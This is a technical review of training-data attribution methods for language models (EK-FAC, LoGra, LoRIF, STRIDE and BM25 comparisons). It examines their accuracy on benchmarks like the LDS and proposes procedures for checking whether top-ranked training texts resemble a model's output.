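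Smaller projections appear more accurate when the damping is fixed at a low value, but tuning the damping at each size reverses that result. A setting that works on one model may also fail on another. Computing scores from the checkpoint after epoch 5 worked best on MNIST but poorly on the CIFAR task. Later checkpoints sometimes gave a lower LDS than earlier ones, which the 2025 paper leaves as an open question.

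The paper also proposes a way to choose the damping without retraining any models. As damping increases, the LDS usually rises to a single peak and then falls. The method estimates where that peak is by analysing how the Pearson version of the LDS changes with damping, and replaces the part that would require retraining with a quantity computed from gradients. It worked for several variants of influence functions. Because the method aims to maximise the LDS, the damping it selects may not be best for the top ten examples.

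### LoRIF: more dimensions in less space

LoRIF stores gradients in compressed form so that a projection can keep more dimensions. After a LoGra-style projection, the gradient of one layer for one training example is a matrix with d₂ rows and d₁ columns. LoRIF approximates this matrix as a sum of c products, each a column vector times a row vector, and stores only those vectors. This reduces storage from d₁d₂ numbers to c(d₁ + d₂). For one of GPT-2's multilayer perceptron layers, a projected gradient one-sixteenth the size of the original has 192 × 768 = 147,456 entries. With c = 1, LoRIF stores 960 numbers.

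A projection this large also makes the curvature matrix hard to store and invert. For that single layer, the matrix would take more than 80 GB. LoRIF therefore measures curvature along only the r strongest directions of the training gradients and treats it as zero in all other directions, so damping alone determines their weight.

LoRIF's approximation differs from projecting onto the strongest directions, which deletes all the others. In the two-parameter example from the first section, projection onto the steep direction reduced the score of training example B from 2.5 to 0 and wrongly ranked A first. LoRIF's approximation would give B a score of 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is twice the correct value but still ranks B first.

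*LoRIF* (2026) tests the method on GPT-2 small with WikiText-103, split into 232,585 training passages of 512 tokens each. The test uses 487 queries and 100 subsets, with five models trained on each subset. The table shows the projection size before compression and the time to score all the queries once the gradients are stored.

| Method | Share of gradient entries kept by the projection | LDS | Storage | Scoring time |
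|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | No projection | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF without gradient compression | 1/16 | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB | 26 minutes |
| LoRIF, c = 32 | 1/16 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 4.8 minutes |
| LoGra | 1/64 | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |
| TrackStar | 1/64 | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 4.0 minutes |
| LoGra | 1/256 | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, c = 1 | 1/16 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
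| LoRIF, c = 1 | 1/256 | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 seconds |
| LoGra | 1/1,024 | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 1/64 | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |
| Representation similarity | None | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

How well "slightly below EK-FAC" describes LoGra depends on LoGra's size. LoGra reached 79% of EK-FAC's LDS when it kept one entry in 64, 54% with one in 256, and 35% with one in 1,024. The largest LoGra run in the table scored all the queries about 340 times as fast as EK-FAC.

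The version of LoRIF without gradient compression matched EK-FAC within the margin of error while using projected gradients. Its LDS was 0.388, against 0.394 for EK-FAC, and it took 26 minutes instead of 20 hours. It did not score higher than EK-FAC, even though it estimated curvature from the projected gradients without assuming a factorised structure. On this benchmark, projection size explains the results well, and any advantage from a more faithful curvature estimate is too small to detect.

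LoRIF mainly saves storage compared with LoGra. At an LDS near 0.21 or 0.14, it needs about a ninth of the space. At the high end, it is more accurate than LoGra in slightly less space, but takes 36% longer to score the queries and about six hours to prepare instead of 37 minutes. Compression also reduces accuracy. With one-sixteenth of the entries and the same number of curvature directions, setting c = 1 lowers the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207. *LoRIF* also reports results for FactGraSS, which shrinks projected gradients with random masks and sparse projections. At 17 GiB, FactGraSS had an LDS of 0.097, less than half of LoRIF's.

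The two methods also use different damping. LoGra uses the usual tenth of the mean eigenvalue, while LoRIF takes that mean over only the strongest directions, a choice made because it "works well". Because damping matters so much, some of LoRIF's lead at the high end may come from this difference.

### Single examples and top-ranked examples

The LDS removes half of the data at a time, so *LoRIF* adds an experiment that removes a single example. It chose 50 passages at random from a fixed training set of 1,024 and trained a model without each one. It repeated this with 50 seeds to average out the noise, for 2,550 training runs in all. Runs with the same seed shared starting parameters and batch order, so they differed only in the missing passage.

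The average rank correlation between scores and measured leave-one-out effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra. These values are encouraging because the correlation in earlier leave-one-out tests was often close to zero. It helps that one passage has more effect in a set of 1,024 than in a normal training set, and that the team averaged each method's scores over 50 models. A user with one model should expect a lower correlation. But some retraining noise remains even after 50 seeds, which would make the measured correlations too low.

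Another experiment removed the top-ranked passages from the full training set for each of ten queries. It showed no clear advantage for LoRIF at the top of the ranking.

| Passages removed for each query | Rise in perplexity, LoRIF | Rise in perplexity, LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Top 128 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 2.87 | 2.77 |
| Top 10% | 7.87 | 7.63 |
| Top 25% | 13.11 | 12.71 |

The margin of error rules out a tie only at 25%, or 58,146 passages. LoRIF's higher LDS therefore made no measurable difference for the 128 most influential passages, which is far more than a person would read.

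The table has no random removals for comparison, and models with less data also took fewer training steps, which accounts for part of every increase in perplexity. Removing the lowest-ranked 25% also shortened training, but the queries' perplexity fell by 4.2 for LoRIF and 4.1 for LoGra, which helps rule out shorter training as the only cause of the increases. Both rankings therefore separate passages that help a query from passages that hurt it.

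### How accurate is EK-FAC itself?

Agreement with EK-FAC is evidence that a fast estimate is accurate only to the extent that EK-FAC is accurate itself. The best-supported figure for EK-FAC's accuracy on a language model is the LDS of 0.464 that Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, which closely matches an earlier value of 0.468 ± 0.015 for the same setup. Because the result has been replicated, other teams can use it to check their own EK-FAC implementations. A score far below 0.464 in this setup probably indicates a fault in their code or settings.

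EK-FAC's LDS varies with the setup, and *LoRIF*'s 0.394 comes from a larger dataset. A fast method's LDS is therefore comparable only with EK-FAC's in the same experiment.

Retraining noise explains little of EK-FAC's shortfall from 1. With five seeds and the median noise ratio of 0.39, correcting for the noise would raise EK-FAC's score from 0.464 to only about 0.48. This is equivalent to a Pearson correlation of about 0.5, so EK-FAC's sums account for roughly a quarter of the variation that the choice of data causes. A fast method that scores slightly below EK-FAC leaves slightly more than three quarters of that variation unexplained.

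EK-FAC and uncompressed LoRIF have nearly equal LDS values, but their top ten training examples could still differ. Comparing the two rankings directly would settle this and requires no retraining.

### STRIDE: influence without gradients

STRIDE estimates influence from small changes to a model's outputs instead of from gradients:

1. Assign each training example to several random subsets.
2. For each subset, learn a small adjustment, computed from the frozen model's activations, that shifts its predictions. The adjustment should make texts in the subset more probable and leave predictions on other texts nearly unchanged.
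3. Apply every adjustment to the query and record how much its loss changes.
4. Find a short list of examples whose scores, added up within each subset, reproduce those changes. All other examples receive a score of zero.

The method needs no retrained models. *STRIDE* (2026) describes the adjustments as mimicking the effect of retraining on each subset, but they are trained only to improve predictions on the subset's own texts. The LDS is therefore needed to check whether they resemble real retraining.

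The paper measured the LDS on four Nanochat language models, pretrained on between 2.7 and 18.2 billion tokens, with 256 subsets and 500 queries. The baselines include AirRep, a text encoder trained to predict influence, and two measures of text similarity that don't use the Nanochat models. GTE compares texts by their embeddings, and TF-IDF, like BM25, compares them by shared words.

| Method | 286 million parameters | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion | Runtime in hours |
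|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not feasible | 116.1 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |

STRIDE has the highest LDS at every size. The abstract's claim that it is more than 12 times faster than the strongest baselines is based on AirRep. STRIDE is about five times as fast as LoGra. The AirRep and LoGra runtimes are extrapolated, because neither method could finish at 1.38 billion parameters on the available hardware.

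All the values are low. STRIDE's Pearson correlations for the four models are between 0.11 and 0.16, so they account for 1% to 3% of the variation between subsets. LoGra scores only slightly higher than GTE on the three smaller models and lower on the largest. Without an EK-FAC run on the same models, we can't tell whether LoGra did badly or attribution is hard for pretraining.

The subset models may also not represent full pretraining. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest model needed about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or more than four days on an H100 graphics card at a typical rate. Training 256 such models on half of the data would take about a year and a half on the single H100 that the paper lists. The subset models were probably trained for much less time, in which case the LDS does not measure the effect of data on full pretraining.

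STRIDE has to assume that each output depends on only a few dozen training examples, because in its largest setting it uses 1,000 subsets to score about 11.4 million examples. Sparse recovery requires roughly k ln(n/k) measurements to find k influential examples among n, which is already 617 for k = 50. In the pretraining tests, STRIDE gave a typical query 53 to 56 examples with non-zero scores. Grosse and colleagues instead found that influence in large language models was spread over many sequences. STRIDE's short lists can't settle this disagreement, because the method is designed to produce them.

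The tail-patch results give STRIDE little additional support. The paper reports 12 values for the pretrained models, one for each combination of four model sizes and three list lengths, and counts negative values as successes. Ten are negative, but most are tiny, and the three for the largest model are −0.0025, +0.0055 and −0.0013. If STRIDE had found the main causes of the outputs, I'd expect a clearer effect.

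### Fine-tuning and practical tasks

*STRIDE* also compares methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, after fine-tuning on four sets of instructions or conversations. The established methods rank in a different order here than on GPT-2.

| Method | Alpaca | Tulu | FLAN | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.243 | 0.161 | 0.193 | 0.400 |
| AirRep | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.461 |
| TracIn | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.148 | 0.106 |
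| LoGra | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.248 |
| TF-IDF | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 0.249 |
| GTE | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.268 |

TracIn, which ignores curvature, beats LoGra on three of the four datasets. In the GPT-2 experiment in *LoRIF*, however, LoGra's LDS was more than five times that of the gradient dot product. The reversal could come from the type of training, TracIn's use of several checkpoints, or LoGra's settings. The 2025 study of hyperparameters showed that poor damping alone can reduce a method's LDS by two thirds. The SafeRLHF column deserves little weight because all 500 queries share the same five subsets.

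These differences hardly matter for some purposes. In a test of data selection, each method chose 1,000 of the 100,000 FLAN examples for each of 66 tasks, and the team fine-tuned a new model on each selection. They scored each model by the word overlap between its answers and the reference answers.

| Selection method | Word overlap (F1) | LDS on FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 49.9 | 0.133 |
| AirRep | 49.7 | 0.211 |
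| STRIDE | 49.7 | 0.193 |
| TF-IDF | 49.5 | 0.025 |
| Random choice | 43.0 | Not reported |

Every method beat random selection by about 6.5 to 7 points. TF-IDF did almost as well as the best attribution method, although its LDS is close to zero. Finding texts on the right subject may be enough to select training data for a known task, and a high LDS adds little.

A test with a known answer gives a different view of LoGra. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text mixed with 100 copies of each of a few dozen problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The fine-tuned models solved 82% to 90% of these leaked problems, compared with about 10% to 12% of those that weren't leaked. The team checked whether each method gave the leaked copy an extreme score when the same problem was the query.

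LoGra placed the copy among its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores for 62% of the leaked problems. In one model with 45 leaked problems, it ranked the copy near the top for 15 and near the bottom for 12. For those 12, LoGra estimated that training on an exact copy of the query had made the query less likely, which is implausible for a model that had memorised most of the problems. STRIDE alone found 33% of the copies. AirRep ranked 92% of them in its top ten, but it did so about equally often whether or not the model had memorised the problem, so it was detecting identical text.

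LoGra may still estimate leave-one-out effects accurately despite these failures. With 100 copies in the data, removing one should change almost nothing, and the gradient of a memorised text is often close to zero. But for that model, an auditor who searched only LoGra's top-ranked examples would have missed most of the leaked questions.

### From GPT-2 to models with billions of parameters

Choe and colleagues measured LoGra's accuracy on GPT-2 and smaller models, then applied the method to Llama3-8B-Instruct. There they compared its speed and memory use with EK-FAC's, but judged its accuracy only by reading the top-ranked texts. The larger run also differed from the accuracy tests in other ways that could affect accuracy.

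The projection was much coarser relative to the model's size. Llama3-8B has 224 weight matrices in its attention and multilayer perceptron layers. If LoGra projects each one to 64 dimensions per side and stores the results at two bytes per number, a billion tokens in texts of 512 tokens would take about 3.6 TB, close to the 3.5 TB that the paper reports. LoGra would then have kept 4,096 numbers per matrix, or about one gradient entry in 8,000. Keeping one in 64, as in the best LoGra run on GPT-2, would take between 400 and 500 TB.

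How much accuracy this projection loses depends on what determines the necessary size. If it is the share of entries kept, the 8-billion-parameter run was far coarser than the GPT-2 run that reached only 35% of EK-FAC's LDS. In the theory of Hu and colleagues, the necessary size depends instead on the effective dimension, which need not grow in proportion to the number of parameters. But the projection was also small in absolute terms. It kept 4,096 numbers per matrix, which is between the 9,216 and 2,304 kept in GPT-2's multilayer perceptron layers by the LoGra runs with an LDS of 0.214 and 0.137.

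The run on Llama also ranked texts by normalised scores. Its billion tokens came from OpenWebText, whose overlap with Llama 3's training data is only presumed. The overlap is better documented for the other two models that Choe and colleagues examined. GPT-2 XL's developers built its training set in the same way as OpenWebText, and Pythia's data includes an extended version of OpenWebText. If Llama never trained on a text, removing that text would have no effect, whatever its score.

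*LoRIF* scores the fine-tuning data of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, two models whose developers published both the parameters and the data, so the scored examples are known to have been part of the training. With c = 1, its compressed gradients retain 30% to 38% of the squared length of the projected gradients in GPT-2, 31% to 39% in OLMo, and 55% to 74% in Apertus, so the compression doesn't get worse with scale in these three models. These percentages don't include what the projection itself discards, which is the main worry for LoGra.

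At this size, the paper relies on tail-patch scores. These can be compared only within a model, because the two tests used different learning rates and numbers of retrieved examples.

| Model | Method | Share of gradient entries kept by the projection | Tail-patch score (%) | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Representation similarity | None | 0.14 | 17 GiB |
| OLMo-3-7B | Gradient dot product | 1/16,384 | 0.41 | 1,639 GiB |
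| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 1/16,384 | 0.55 | 1,639 GiB |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, c = 1 | 1/16,384 | 0.50 | 81 GiB |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, c = 1 | 1/256 | 0.99 | 647 GiB |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 1/262,144 | 0.18 | 1,815 GiB |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, c = 1 | 1/65,536 | 0.26 | 334 GiB |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, c = 1 | 1/4,096 | 0.39 | 1,335 GiB |

On OLMo, the same method scored twice as high with 64 times as many dimensions. The smaller projection, which kept one entry in 16,384, therefore missed a good deal, and LoGra's run on Llama kept only about twice that share. The method's margin over the plain dot product is also much smaller on OLMo than on GPT-2. I take this as evidence against assuming that the "slightly below EK-FAC" result from the small benchmarks also holds for the large run.

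In the Nanochat results, LoGra's LDS stayed between 0.11 and 0.13 while the model grew nearly fivefold, which is some evidence that accuracy doesn't collapse as models grow. But the largest model had only 1.38 billion parameters, and the LDS was already so low that it couldn't have fallen much.

Comparing LoGra directly with EK-FAC on Llama3-8B would take little compute. At the 12.2 pairs per second that Choe and colleagues measured for EK-FAC, scoring 10,000 texts for 50 queries would take about 11 hours on one A100. Estimating EK-FAC's curvature factors from a million tokens would add less than an hour. The 10,000 texts should include LoGra's top-ranked examples for each query as well as a random sample, because agreement on ordinary texts is weak evidence of agreement on the top-ranked ones. A low correlation between the two methods' scores would show that the coarse projection had changed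 them. The comparison would not test how well EK-FAC itself predicts retraining at 8 billion parameters.

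## How to check whether top-ranked data resembles the output

Reading the top-ranked texts takes far less work than computing a second set of scores, and it is how Choe and colleagues judged LoGra's results on models with billions of parameters. But a reader looking for a connection between two texts can usually find one. When the team asked Llama3-8B-Instruct for a tweet about environmental degradation, LoGra's top-ranked text was an advertisement for a safe-driving contest in Seattle. The team called this a failure, but a generous reader could argue that both texts are appeals to act together for the common good. A resemblance check therefore needs rules for judging such cases, set before anyone sees the results.

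### The procedure

1. Choose the queries before computing any scores, and keep all of them in the results. Fifty outputs drawn at random are better evidence than a handful of memorable ones.
2. Retrieve the ten highest-ranked training texts for each query.
3. From the same pool of texts, take three sets of controls: ten random texts, the ten best matches by BM25, and the ten closest by representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts.
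4. Merge the four lists, remove duplicates, shuffle the texts and hide which method found each one.
5. Have two people independently rate every text from 0 to 3 on topic, style, wording and factual support. Factual support means that the text states or implies something the output claims.
6. Reveal the methods, then average each method's ratings within each query and across queries.

With 50 queries, each person rates up to 2,000 texts, which takes about 33 hours at a minute per text. A tester with less time can retrieve five texts per method instead of ten. Cutting queries would do more harm, because texts retrieved for the same query tend to get similar ratings.

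The random texts show how much resemblance arises by chance. In a pool of news articles, for example, many texts will share a topic with any query about politics. If a BM25 filter has narrowed the pool, as in Grosse and colleagues' work, the random texts must come from the filtered pool. Otherwise the comparison will count resemblance due to the filter as evidence for the attribution method.

BM25 and representation similarity show how much resemblance a plain search can find. An attribution method doesn't have to match their ratings, because it ranks texts by influence rather than similarity. But if its list is nearly the same as theirs, the influence computation has added little.

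Relevance and factual support should be rated separately because a text can match the output in only one respect. Given the words "Cristiano Ronaldo is", the language model Pythia-1.4B called him the best player in world football and mentioned his Ballon d'Or awards. The text LoGra ranked first was about unequal pay in US women's football, and the second was about Ronaldinho, a different player. Only the third mentioned Ronaldo's award. All three texts might get similar marks for relevance, but the third would be rated higher for factual support.

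Raters should also see complete texts. Choe and colleagues cut many of the retrieved texts in their published examples to short passages, and highlighted important keywords by hand in the main figure. This makes the examples easier to read but draws attention to whatever the texts have in common.

The ten lowest-ranked texts are also worth retrieving, because in the *STRIDE* test with leaked mathematics problems, LoGra gave strongly negative scores to some exact copies of the query.

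### Class matches and randomised models

An early version of this check, for classifiers, comes from Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They studied explanations of the form "this is a cat because it resembles these training images of cats". Such an explanation is plausible if it convinces users, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. The team proposed two minimum requirements for plausibility and borrowed one for faithfulness from earlier work on image explanations:

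- **Identical class test.** The top-ranked training example must belong to the class that the model predicted for the query.
- **Identical subclass test.** The experimenter merges the original classes at random into two large ones and trains a classifier on those. The top-ranked example must still come from the query's original class, so a frog is a wrong answer for a cat even if the two now share a label.
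- **Model randomisation test.** The experimenter ranks the training data with the trained model, then with an untrained model whose parameters are random. The two rankings should have a correlation near zero, because a ranking that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned.

The team ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of measurements. Each test used 500 queries and ten repetitions. The last two columns show the average share of queries that passed.

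| Ranking method | Passed the randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence function, normalised | Yes | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | Yes | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of the raw inputs | No | 0.669 | 0.621 |

Comparing raw inputs, which ignores the model, gave more plausible results than influence functions did. Choosing between the two methods by resemblance alone would therefore favour the one that can't explain anything about the model. The randomisation test rules out raw-input comparison, but it is easy to pass, since a method that assigned scores at random would pass with a correlation of zero.

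Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, the only method that did well on all three tests. Part of its success on the class test follows from its formula. For logistic regression, they show that

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the inputs of the query and the training example, and r and r′ are their residuals, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With two classes, the residual is always a positive multiple of (−1, 1) for one class and of (1, −1) for the other, so the first factor is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ, whatever the model's parameters are. If the inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness, examples with matching labels always rank at least as high as the others, so even a model with random parameters would pass the class test.

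The formula gives no such guarantee on the subclass test. When the team ranked examples by the residuals alone, the success rate on this test was close to chance. The subclass test is therefore better for checking whether a method finds specific resemblances. Language models have no classes in this sense, but their training data often has labels, such as the source website or the subject of a question. A tester can use a broad label as the class and a narrow one as the subclass.

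The randomisation test also applies here. It requires one more pass over the candidate texts with a copy of the model that has random parameters. If the top-ranked texts hardly change, their resemblance to the query comes from the texts themselves and provides no evidence about what the model learned.

### Outliers at the top of every list

Influence functions did badly on the class test because of a few training examples with very long gradients. A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. A training gradient of length 100 with a cosine of 0.02 therefore gets a higher score than one of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9, even though it is nearly perpendicular to the query's gradient. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions and gradient dot products selected only such examples, often regardless of their class.

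Choe and colleagues took the normalisation they use against such outliers from *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020). Barshan and colleagues noticed that the most influential examples were often mislabelled or unusual, and that many queries shared the same ones. They collected the five highest-ranked training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Plain influence functions returned only 4,869 different images. The model gave the correct labels of these images a mean probability of 0.51, so many of them were hard for it to classify. Normalised scores returned 26,550 different images, with a mean probability of 0.92.

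Counting how often the same texts rank near the top for different queries is a useful first check on any attribution run, since it needs no raters. With 50 queries and ten texts for each, the lists have 500 places. If a few dozen texts fill most of them and the queries cover different subjects, outliers are probably dominating the scores.

The normalisation starts from a different question than influence functions do. Barshan and colleagues ask which example could change the query's loss most if its weight could change only until the model's losses in general had moved by a fixed amount. An example with a large effect on everything reaches that limit after a tiny change in weight. The solution is

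relative influence = influence / √(self-influence)

where self-influence is gᵀH⁻¹g, the influence of the training example on itself. Suppose training example A has an influence of 10 on the query and a self-influence of 100, while B has an influence of 4 and a self-influence of 4. Their relative influences are 1 and 2, so B now ranks first. Removing A would still change the query's loss more.

In one case, a network classified surnames by language, and the query was "Vasyukov", a Russian name. Plain influence gave the highest ranks to Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and "Tzarakov". Most users would prefer the second list as an explanation, but someone looking for errors in the training data might learn more from the first.

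The second list looks better but isn't necessarily a better estimate of influence. Barshan and colleagues checked this for a logistic regression on handwritten digits by removing the top-ranked training image for each of 100 queries and retraining.

| Top-ranked image chosen by | Change in the query's loss (± standard error) | Overall change in the training losses |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.879 |
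| Relative influence | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.068 |

The images chosen by relative influence affected the query about as much as those chosen by influence functions, but had about a thirteenth of the overall effect on the model. Normalisation therefore selected images more specific to the query, with no sign that they were more influential. It also selected images more similar to the query. In the same model, 26% to 35% of the images selected by relative influence were among the query's nearest neighbours, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% of those selected by influence functions. A rater would probably score the normalised list higher for that similarity alone.

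A tester should run the resemblance check on both the normalised and unnormalised scores, and report which one produced each result. LoGra's published examples from large models all use relative influence, which is normalised, so they aren't evidence that its unnormalised scores rank sensible texts first.

A text's influence score is a sum of contributions from its tokens, and sometimes a few tokens supply nearly all of it. Grosse and colleagues flag texts of this kind. Normalising by self-influence doesn't remove these outliers, because it corrects the length of the gradient but not its direction. If one strange token dominates both the query's gradient and the training text's, the cosine between the gradients can be high even when the rest of the two texts is unrelated. Such cases are easy to find by computing the share of each score that comes from its five largest token contributions.

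### What LoGra retrieved

Choe and colleagues published three examples in the main text and 15 more in an appendix. In most of those from Llama3-8B-Instruct and GPT-2 XL, the retrieved texts somewhat resemble the output. The resemblance is much weaker in those from Pythia-1.4B. The selection below includes several kinds of match.

| Model | Subject of the output | Top-ranked text | What they share |
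|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | A product for manipulating dreams | A scientific article on inducing lucid dreams | Topic |
| Llama 3 | A comic strip about a software engineer | A scene from a work of fiction | Dialogue, hesitant speech, morning coffee |
| Llama 3 | How to become a billionaire | Advice on reaching the top in WordPress development | Tone and general message |
| Llama 3 | A tweet about environmental degradation | The safe-driving contest | An appeal to the public, at most |
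| GPT-2 XL | Whether people can fall in love with robots | A report on political campaign finance | Nothing obvious |
| Pythia | Whether AI removes the need for human intelligence | An essay on reversing climate change | The opening words "The answer is" |
| Pythia | The US healthcare system | A profile of a man who had a heart transplant | Health, loosely |

Only the lucid-dream article clearly matches on topic. The scene retrieved for the comic strip has nothing to do with software, but its characters talk over coffee and stumble over their words, much as the engineer does in the comic. A rater who considered only topic would have given the scene a zero, so style needs its own rating. The team didn't label this match a failure, and the scene may well be the sort of text from which a model learns to write dialogue.

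The second and third texts for the healthcare query consist almost entirely of machine-readable links to images. Pythia's response began with a normal sentence about healthcare, then turned into a long, garbled web address. Choe and colleagues suspect that this address dominated the query's gradient and led LoGra to rank pages full of addresses highly. If they are right, LoGra found texts that resemble the garbled address, a part of the output that few users would want explained.

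Fifteen examples without controls or ratings aren't enough to estimate how often LoGra retrieves relevant texts. They are more useful for forming hypotheses about why it sometimes doesn't.

### Testing the explanations for irrelevant texts

Choe and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures, and each one makes predictions that a tester can check.

Top-ranked texts may fail to resemble the output because the output was incoherent. If the model wrote nonsense, the gradient may contain no meaningful information to match. This fits the observation that failures were more common with Pythia, whose outputs were generally worse. Because influence can be computed for any text, a tester could give Pythia the coherent answers that Llama 3 wrote and see whether the retrieved texts improve. A simpler test for the healthcare query is to leave the tokens of the web address out of the query's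 loss and recompute the scores. The pages of links should then rank lower. Incoherence can't explain every failure, though, because Pythia's answer about AI and human intelligence was clear and LoGra still ranked an essay on climate change first.

**The sample held no similar text.** LoGra searched only a billion tokens, so there may have been nothing better to find. A tester can check by searching the same sample with BM25 and representation similarity. If raters judge the results close to the output but LoGra ranked them low, a shortage of similar texts doesn't explain LoGra's poor matches. The published examples already count against this explanation in one case. When GPT-2 XL answered the question "Will AI replace humans?", LoGra retrieved two texts about whether machines will outperform people. If both models' searches used the same sample, as the description of the experiment suggests,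 it contained texts much closer to Pythia's answer than the climate essay.

**The top-ranked texts may matter for reasons that people can't see.** Gradients may reflect features that help the model predict text but mean nothing to a reader. Rereading the texts can't test this explanation, because it is compatible with any list. A tester has to measure the texts' effect, either with tail-patch steps or, on a small model, by removing the texts and retraining. The explanation fails if the texts raise the output's probability no more than random texts of the same length do.

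For Pythia, the team gives a more specific version of the third explanation. Influence functions give higher scores to texts that would reduce the loss at the model's current parameters, so the results depend on what the model still has to learn. A model that has made only one pass over low-quality data may still be learning patterns such as random email addresses. A model that has trained longer on better data would gain more from texts similar in meaning to the query. If so, retrieved texts should resemble the query more as training goes on. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from many stages of training, so anyone with enough computing power can test this by running the same queries on early and late checkpoints.

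All these explanations assume that LoGra's scores are correct, but the scores may be wrong. Repeating the run with a new random projection would show which texts rank highly by chance, since those texts should drop out of the list. I'd then use EK-FAC to score the remaining texts and the best BM25 matches before looking for features that people can't see.

### Counting the texts that two methods share

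Human ratings take time and differ from person to person. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, replaced them with a count. They ranked the same documents by BM25 and by influence, then measured how many documents the two lists had in common:

1. They had the language model Gemini write 100 short prompts on varied topics, such as "Renewable energy sources include", and checked them by hand.
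2. Each of six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, completed every prompt. The prompt and the response together formed the query.
3. They drew 100,000 documents at random from DCLM, a public collection of web text, and cut each one to 300 tokens.
4. For every query, they ranked the documents by BM25 and by the absolute size of their EK-FAC influence.
5. They divided the number of documents that appeared in both top 100 lists by 100.

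For OLMo2-1B, the top-100 lists from EK-FAC and BM25 shared 11% of their documents on average. Two unrelated rankings would share an average of 100 × 100 / 100,000 = 0.1 documents, or 0.1%. The overlap was therefore about 110 times what chance would produce, but an average of 89 of EK-FAC's top 100 documents were missing from BM25's.

EK-FAC also ranked BM25's top documents highly more often than BM25 did EK-FAC's. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among EK-FAC's top 1,000, while 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 were among BM25's top 1,000. Chance would give 1% in both cases. The difference was larger further down the rankings, where EK-FAC's top 20,000 included about 80% of BM25's top documents and BM25's top 20,000 included about 65% of EK-FAC's. A paired statistical test across queries showed that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance at nearly all depths.

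A likely reason is that sharing words with the query is only one way a document can be influential. A document that repeats the query's rare words usually has some influence, so EK-FAC ranks it fairly high. But a document can also be influential because it has a similar structure or expresses the same idea in different words, and BM25 can't detect either. EK-FAC's list may also contain documents that made the response less likely, since the team ranked by absolute influence.

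This asymmetry matters to anyone who filters documents with BM25 before computing influence, which Anders and colleagues suggest doing to save compute. On their figures, keeping only the fifth of documents that BM25 ranks highest would lose about 35% of EK-FAC's top 100. They also tested how well each method separates the other's top 100 from random documents, measured as the chance that a top document scores higher than a random one (0.5 is guessing). EK-FAC reached 0.83 on BM25's top documents, and BM25 reached 0.63 on EK-FAC's. The 0.63 is the relevant figure for a filter, but it may be too low because the team pooled the scores from all queries, and BM25 gives higher scores to longer queries. Interpolating linearly between the percentages for single queries gives about 0.75.

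Agreement averaged 11% but varied widely between queries. For "Renewable energy sources include", the two methods' top three documents matched very closely. For "If you look closely, you will notice", they had no resemblance. This may be because only the first prompt contains rare words that point to a subject, but the team didn't sort the prompts by type. Anyone repeating the measurement should report the agreement for each query as well as the mean.

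High agreement with BM25 does not prove that an influence estimate is good, because BM25 agrees perfectly with itself and estimates no influence. Anders and colleagues found that plain gradient dot products had an agreement of only 1%, and conclude that better estimators agree more with BM25. But the low figure may reflect outliers at the top of the dot product's list. A run with normalised gradients would show whether it does. BM25 also makes mistakes as a measure of resemblance. For a query about opening a locked door, its third document was about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, while EK-FAC ranked the same document 9,772nd.

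The count also has practical limits. EK-FAC took about an hour per prompt on 16 graphics cards, even with so few documents. The team also used the same sample of DCLM text for all six models. OLMo2's training data includes DCLM text, but some of the other models may never have trained on it.

### Finding the original of a paraphrase

*Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) describes a test with a known right answer, which ratings and counts don't provide. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased 988 prompt-response pairs from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model. Each paraphrase served as a query, and the method being tested had to rank its original first among five candidates, which BM25 had chosen for their similar wording. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

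They argue that a method must pass this test to be reliable. Training on a paraphrase should change the model in almost the same way as training on the original, so a method that can't rank the original above other texts with similar wording can't be trusted on harder queries.

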